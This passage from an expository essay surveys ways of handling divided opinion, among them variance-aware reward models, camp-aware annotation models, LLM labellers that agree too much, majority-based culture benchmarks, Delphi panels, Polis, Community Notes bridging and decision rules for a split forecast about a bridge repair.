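A small gap between two scores can mean that a group is split into two camps with strong views or that its members hardly care. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the standard formula gives A a lead of about 0.4 in both cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this with a reward model that gives each reply a variance as well as an average score, to distinguish replies that divide people from those that leave them indifferent. On four public datasets in which preferences diverge, the model consistently predicted people's choices better than the alternatives, and chatbots trained with it also did better.

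Siththaranjan and colleagues had tried the same idea in 2023 on data in which some people had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all of the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When they ranked each reply by the low end of a learned range of scores, this fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points. This caution suits safety questions, but on a question about manners it would favour bland replies.

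Another approach is to learn separate scores for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a single model that infers a new user's scores from a few of that user's choices. This avoids pooling only if the system can identify the user and is allowed to give different users different answers.

For labels, Ivey and colleagues changed MACE so that each camp has its own correct answer to every item. In their simulations, the new model recovered both camps' labels, and its reliability estimates correlated with the true figures at 0.81 instead of 0.58. The model needs enough labels from the smaller camp. With five labellers per item, it recovered that camp's labels with 92% accuracy when the camp made up 30% of the pool, but a camp of 10% needed more than 15 labellers per item. Small camps are easy to miss because, if one labeller in five belongs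 to the camp and each item has five labellers, none of the camp's members will label about a third of the items.

The model also needs each person's camp as an input, and Ivey and colleagues used demographic groups. On real judgements of politeness, a program trained on the resulting labels predicted each group's answers better than programs trained on pooled or raw labels. On judgements of offensiveness, the labels made no significant difference, probably because age, race, gender and education didn't determine what people found offensive there. Gürkan and Suchow's consensus model instead finds camps from the answers, but the number it finds can depend heavily on its assumptions.

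Some remedies still hide the disagreement in their final answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects that methods designed for diverse preferences often still train the system towards one selected answer, even where several are acceptable. This objection partly applies to the persona method of Dao-Sy and colleagues, which adjusts a language model's moral choices for a given country. The method moves the model's answer towards the average of four personas, then looks for a nearby answer that none of them strongly dislikes. On dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash, it brought six of seven models 10 to 24% closer to the measured preferences of people in 20 countries. But most of the gain came from the personas' average and a running average of earlier decisions for the same country, and the target was a single set of preferences for each country.

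### Language models that agree too much

Language models increasingly do the labelling. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests Dawid–Skene for combining several models that may have different biases. This works if the models don't make the same mistakes.

Pothugunta and Lalor tested how far language models agree with people and with each other. They had ten models answer World Values Survey questions on 12 subjects as people from each of the ten countries would, using six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They estimated one answer key for the models and another for the human respondents, and measured the share of questions on which the two keys matched. They also measured how much more of the variation the largest shared pattern explained among the models than among the people. A positive figure means that the models agreed with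 each other more than the people did.

| Subject | Keys match, ethnically diverse countries | Keys match, less diverse countries | Extra agreement, diverse (points) | Extra agreement, less diverse (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +22.8 | +12.1 |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +16.7 | +17.6 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +20.2 | +15.0 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −3.1 | −30.5 |

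On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the human answer but agreed on it much more than people do. On happiness, they reached no clear consensus, especially for the less diverse countries. Science and technology is the most worrying subject for using models as labellers, because the models agreed with each other on answers that mostly weren't the human ones. Dawid–Skene would rate all ten models as accurate and record their shared answer as the truth.

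The extra agreement is probably somewhat inflated. The 60 sets of answers came from only ten models, three of them versions of the same Qwen model, and the researchers switched off the random variation in the models' output. People's answers vary randomly from moment to moment, which weakens any shared pattern, so models could appear to agree more than people even if the underlying range of views were equally wide. That doesn't explain why the models agreed on the wrong answers on science.

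### Marking culture by majority

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, raise the same problem when they cover culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 of them and found six that treat the majority's answer as the correct one: CASA, CDEval, Moral Bench, Moral Stories, NormAd and Social Chemistry 101. Social Chemistry 101 includes explanations that show people reasoning in different ways, but its developers still trained models on the most common answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that people within a culture constantly argue about its norms, so these benchmarks present disputed norms as settled. They want benchmarks to mark the disputed questions and accept more than one correct answer to them.

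Other design choices make the majority itself doubtful. Many benchmarks rely on a few annotators to represent a whole group, and the majority among them can easily differ from the majority in the population. Several benchmarks also treat a country as one culture, and SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

The critique is qualitative, and AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand, so it doesn't show how many questions have a wrong or disputed answer key. Some questions about manners surely have one answer that nearly everybody in a country shares, so the effect on scores depends on the rest. If a benchmark's population is split 60–40 on three questions in ten, a model that gives the minority answer to those three and the majority answer to the others scores 70%, the same as a model that gets three in ten wrong by anyone's standard. Dao-Sy and colleagues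 report that their persona method also improves scores on NormAd, which tests everyday etiquette in 75 countries. This means the model's answers moved closer to the benchmark's labels, whether or not people in those countries agree with those labels.

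## What can be reported or decided when there is no single consensus?

A benchmark needs one answer key, but a council deciding what to do about a damaged bridge can read two forecasts as easily as one. If its engineers disagree, it can look for a plan that doesn't depend on which of them is right.

### One report per camp

The Delphi method, the best-known way to question a panel of experts, pushes the panel towards a single answer. The RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. A facilitator questions the experts separately, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers (typically the median and the range of the middle half), and asks them to answer again. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method's aim as integrating many experts' opinions into a single prediction. Anonymity stops the most senior person from dominating, and the experts can learn from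 each other's reasons. But some also change their answers simply because most of the panel disagrees with them, and the final answers don't show who changed for which reason.

Suppose the ten builders take part, and after each summary everyone moves 30% of the way towards the median, which stays at 21.5 days. After three summaries, the four pessimists' average estimate has dropped from 80 days to about 42, and the panel's standard deviation has dropped from 29 days to 10. The facilitator could report growing agreement on a repair of about three weeks, although nobody has inspected the foundations again.

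The *policy Delphi*, which Murray Turoff proposed around 1970, keeps the rounds and anonymity of the Delphi method but does not aim for agreement. The facilitator draws out the strongest opposing positions and the reasons for them. Some general advice on Delphi studies now treats disagreement as useful. Schmalz (2020), for instance, notes that projections on which panellists disagree may provide valuable results.

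In *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, Tapio (2003) wrote a separate scenario for each cluster of answers from a panel representing interest groups in Finnish transport. Tapio showed the panellists how GDP, road traffic and carbon dioxide emissions from traffic had developed from 1970 to 1996, then asked how they thought these would probably develop up to 2025 and how they would prefer them to develop. Asking for both separated predictions from values, which Weitzman's survey of discount rates could not do. The panellists also gave their reasons and the policies that would lead to each future, first in a fairly open questionnaire and then in an interview. Tapio used cluster analysis to group the numerical answers, then added the arguments behind each cluster to turn it into a scenario.

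In the builders' case, such a report might give two estimates for the repair, about 20 days if only the deck is worn and about 80 if the foundations are damaged. The council would then know to inspect the foundations.

Tapio concedes that cluster analysis can't ultimately determine how many scenarios to write, though it helps the researcher justify the choice. In the interviews, panellists who gave similar numbers sometimes had different theories behind them, so members of one cluster may still disagree. *The unholy marriage?* reviews seven of these studies, run in Finland between 1999 and 2008. Only one fully integrated the numbers with the arguments, and in the others one kind of material dominated. The scenarios also have no probabilities attached, so readers must still decide how seriously to take each one.

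### Statements that every camp accepts

The consensus postulate for merging beliefs asks for a conclusion that contradicts no member's view. Polis, an open-source web application for public consultations, searches for something similar in large crowds. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software places people on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, divides them into two to five groups, and keeps the number of groups that separates them most cleanly. It then estimates how likely a member of group $g$ is to agree with statement $c$:

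$$P(g,c)=\frac{1+A(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

Here $A$ is the number of group members who agreed and $N$ the number who voted, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted. The score for the statement is the product over all groups:

$$C(c)=\prod_g P(g,c)$$

Small and colleagues call it group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses the name group-informed consensus.

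Suppose 100 residents discuss a bypass, 80 of them in one camp and 20 in the other.

| Statement | Larger camp agrees | Smaller camp agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bypass will help local shops | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% | 0.13 |
| The council should publish its traffic forecasts | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.47 |

A simple vote ranks the first statement higher, but the score ranks the second higher because each camp has the same influence whatever its size. A higher score still doesn't guarantee that every camp agrees. If all 80 members of the larger camp but only 10 of the 20 in the smaller one accept a statement, it scores 0.49, more than the second statement.

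In 2015, Taiwan's government used Polis to consult nearly 2,000 people on whether and how Uber should operate there. The analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 participants, after moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes. One group of participants favoured Uber and another opposed it. Both supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance, and nearly everyone, even the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport generally. Agreement depended heavily on wording. For example, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Letting participants write the statements made it easier to find wordings that both groups accepted.

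However, the groups that agreed safety matters still disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer. Small and colleagues, who built Polis, acknowledge that it needs at least dozens of participants, that early participants don't see later statements unless they return, and that moderators can introduce bias. Because Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, it can't detect when a crowd has only one consensus.

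### How Community Notes looks for agreement

X, formerly Twitter, applies a related idea to fact-checking. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers call this *bridging*. Polis sorts people into groups, but Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the feature's original name), give each rater and each note a position on a continuous scale. Their model predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

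$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n$$

where $\mu$ is a general baseline, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness once the model has allowed for viewpoint. The software chooses all these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(\mu^2+i_u^2+i_n^2)+0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

with the penalties applying to every rater and note. A note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 to appear.

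To see why this rewards agreement between camps, suppose one camp has $f_u=1$, the other has $f_u=-1$, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for everybody. With plenty of ratings, the penalties hardly matter, so the camps' average ratings are $0.2+i_n+f_n$ and $0.2+i_n-f_n$. Averaging the two removes $f_n$, so $i_n$ is the midpoint between the camps' averages minus 0.2, whatever the camps' sizes. If two notes get the same support as the bypass statements, the first has a helpfulness of $(0.95+0.10)/2-0.2\approx0.33$ and stays hidden, while the second has 0.50 and appears.

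When only one camp has rated a note, their praise could reflect either helpfulness or viewpoint. The heavier penalty on $i_n$ makes the model attribute most of it to viewpoint. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that under X's current settings it works like about nine extra ratings exactly at the baseline. If real ratings average 0.5 above the baseline, a note needs 36 of them to reach 0.40, since $36\times0.5/(36+9)=0.40$. A 37th rating only 0.3 above the baseline, though favourable, lowers the result to 0.398, and the note no longer qualifies.

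In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes that had won a simple supermajority of at least 84% reduced agreement by 22%. But Wojcik and colleagues also used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new sample the following April, the model's notes reduced agreement by 26%, but that sample had no supermajority group for comparison. In a separate experiment on the platform, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

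The main problem now is that X publishes few notes and publishes them late. Laprevotte reports that 9% of notes become public, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta's version publishes 6%. About a third of the unpublished notes that pass X's other main tests have good enough ratings but too few of them. Many will never get more, since 44% of the older notes in this position received no further ratings from eligible raters after their first day. According to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026), the monitoring company NewsGuard found in October 2026 that most of the false claims it examined about the US midterms had no public note correcting them.

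Notes appear least often on the most divisive subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X publishes 27% of notes about scams but only 6 to 7% of those about immigration, elections, or Israel and Gaza. Requiring support from both sides also lets either side block a note. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

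The result also depends on which division the system measures. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second axis of disagreement besides left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Including it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third axis added almost nothing. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't by itself get the most divisive of these notes published, because their helpfulness scores are low either way. X would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either.

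### Keeping both probabilities

Neither Polis nor Community Notes would help a council that has to choose a repair. Asha still puts the chance that the bridge will have to close at 1% and Bram at 90%. One option is to keep both figures. In a version that Elkin and Pettigrew describe, two people's estimates of 20% and 40% become the interval from 20% to 40%, so the interval for the bridge would run from 1% to 90%.

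To see what the council could do with this, suppose it has three options. Leaving the bridge alone costs nothing if it would have stayed open, but £100 million if it has to close without warning. Strengthening the piers costs £20 million, or £50 million if they turn out to be failing. A new bridge costs £40 million either way. These are the expected costs, in millions of pounds:

| Option | Asha (1%) | Bram (90%) | Geometric pool (23%) | Linear pool (45.5%) |
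|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 1 | 90 | 23 | 46 |
| Strengthen the piers | 20 | 47 | 27 | 34 |
| Replace the bridge | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Leaving the bridge alone looks cheapest under the geometric pool, and also under a linear pool that gives Asha three-quarters of the weight. But if Bram is right, leaving it alone has an expected cost of £90 million, more than twice the price of a new bridge. A reader can't tell this from the pooled figure of 23%.

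Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. A cautious rule rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. It rejects nothing here, because leaving the bridge alone is best at Asha's figure, replacing it is best at Bram's, and strengthening the piers is cheapest at any probability between about 29% and 67%. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. It also permits all three options if the set is the whole interval, but if the set contains only the engineers' two figures, it excludes strengthening, since neither engineer would choose it.

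Critics object that such rules can leave a decision-maker with no answer. The council can't abstain, because doing nothing means leaving the bridge alone. The interval is also the same whether one engineer in a hundred agrees with Bram or half do, and it narrows slowly as evidence comes in. Suppose a sensor gives a reading nine times as likely if the piers are failing. Asha's probability rises to 8% and Bram's to 99%, so the interval gets slightly wider.

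Still, "no answer" can be useful, because the council learns that the choice depends on the disputed question. Suppose an inspection could settle that question before any work starts. Asha would expect the inspection to save only £0.6 million and Bram £4 million, because each is already nearly sure of the answer. A council that thinks each engineer is equally likely to be right would expect it to save about £15 million.

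In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that nearly always produces an answer. It ranks each option by its expected result under the least favourable probability in the set. The worst expected costs are £90 million for leaving the bridge alone, £47 million for strengthening it and £40 million for replacing it, so under this rule the council should replace it. But Asha's opinion then has no effect on the choice, and would have none even if 99 other engineers shared it.

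### Doing tolerably under every view

The council can also compare each option with the best one on each engineer's view, a method that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. If Asha is right, strengthening the piers costs £19 million more than leaving them alone. If Bram is right, it costs £7 million more than a new bridge. Strengthening is not the best option on either view, but its largest regret, the most it could cost above the best option, is only £19 million, compared with £39 million for replacing the bridge and £50 million for leaving it alone.

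To accept this compromise, the council only has to believe that the work will be worth having if the piers fail and affordable if they don't. It doesn't have to average the two theories and believe that the piers are half-failing. The compromise is compatible with Keith and Morgan's advice to keep rival models apart, since each engineer's model produces its own column of costs.

Choosing by regret is awkward because an option that nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose the government offers to pay for a new bridge if the old piers prove to be failing, but would charge the council £50 million if they prove sound. Bram now expects the best option to cost only £5 million, so strengthening has a regret of £42 million on his view. The offer would make the council switch to replacing the bridge without the government's help, which now has the smallest maximum regret at £39 million, even though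 the council turns the offer down.

A simpler rule limits the expected cost the council can afford on either engineer's view. A limit of £50 million rules out leaving the bridge alone. Of the other two options, the council then picks strengthening, which has the lower expected cost under the linear pool. The limit is arbitrary, but councillors can debate a sum of money more easily than a pooling formula. If Asha is right, though, the council will have spent about £20 million on sound piers.

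All of these comparisons need somebody to list the views first, so they leave out any camp that the panel's organisers never invited.

### Two people who both want a duel

Even when every camp prefers the same option, it may be the wrong choice for the group. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet gave an example in 2004, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −4 and not fighting 0. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects $0.9-0.4=0.5$ from the duel and prefers to fight.

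The two men can't both be right. If $p$ is the chance that the first man wins, his expected gain is $p-4(1-p)=5p-4$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 80%. The second man's expected gain is positive only if $p$ is below 20%, so no single probability makes the duel worthwhile for both. If they average their forecasts, $p$ is 50% and each expects to lose 1.5.

Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, where people agree about what to do only because their disagreements about the facts and about what they want cancel out. Jasper and Kamal's trip to the cinema was another case. Mongin argued that the usual principle that a group should follow its members' unanimous preference doesn't apply here, because the members don't share any reason for it.

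Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler kept the principle only for choices where everybody agrees on the probabilities that matter. They proved that, under some technical conditions, a group that follows this weaker principle must use a linear pool of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities. In 2014, Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler suggested that everyone's agreement should count only if there is at least one probability that they could all hold and still be in favour. The duel fails this test. A weight limit on the bridge could pass it, even if Asha supports the limit because she thinks lorries wear out the deck and Bram because he thinks they push down the piers, since the limit helps whichever engineer is right.

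Searching for statements that all camps accept can also turn up spurious agreement, because people can vote the same way on Polis, or give a note the same rating, for different reasons. Both sides in Taiwan wanted fair regulation, but one thought Uber was already sufficiently regulated and the other complained that the rules were lax, so they may have been voting for opposite policies. Tapio found similar cases in his interviews because he asked panellists to explain their numbers.

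### When one number is still right

Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members use only when they act for the group, from a consensus, which every member adopts as their own opinion. A divided group can use a pooled probability as a compromise without claiming a consensus. This makes sense when the group must act on one figure, its members accept the pooling rule in advance, and no camp would regard the result as a disaster.

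A single number is also reasonable when the disagreement is mostly noise, or when the same choice comes up often enough to correct the pooling using past results. A council with hundreds of ageing bridges can check how often closures follow forecasts like Asha's and Bram's, and weight them accordingly. It can also recover from a mistake about one bridge, which a council with only one bridge may not be able to do.

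A pooled distribution can supply the right number even for a single decision, but that number is often not the average. Suppose the council must fix the length of a ferry hire before the builders start work. Each unused day costs £1,000 and each day without a ferry costs £2,000. The booking with the lowest expected cost is the shortest one that has at least a two-thirds chance of covering the repair. If each of the ten builders' answers is equally likely to be right, that is 78 days, with an expected cost of £36,400, compared with £43,200 for booking the mean of 44 days. Keith would object to turning a count of builders into probabilities, but the exact count matters little here, because the best booking stays between 78 and 82 days as long as the council gives the pessimists more than one chance in three of being right.
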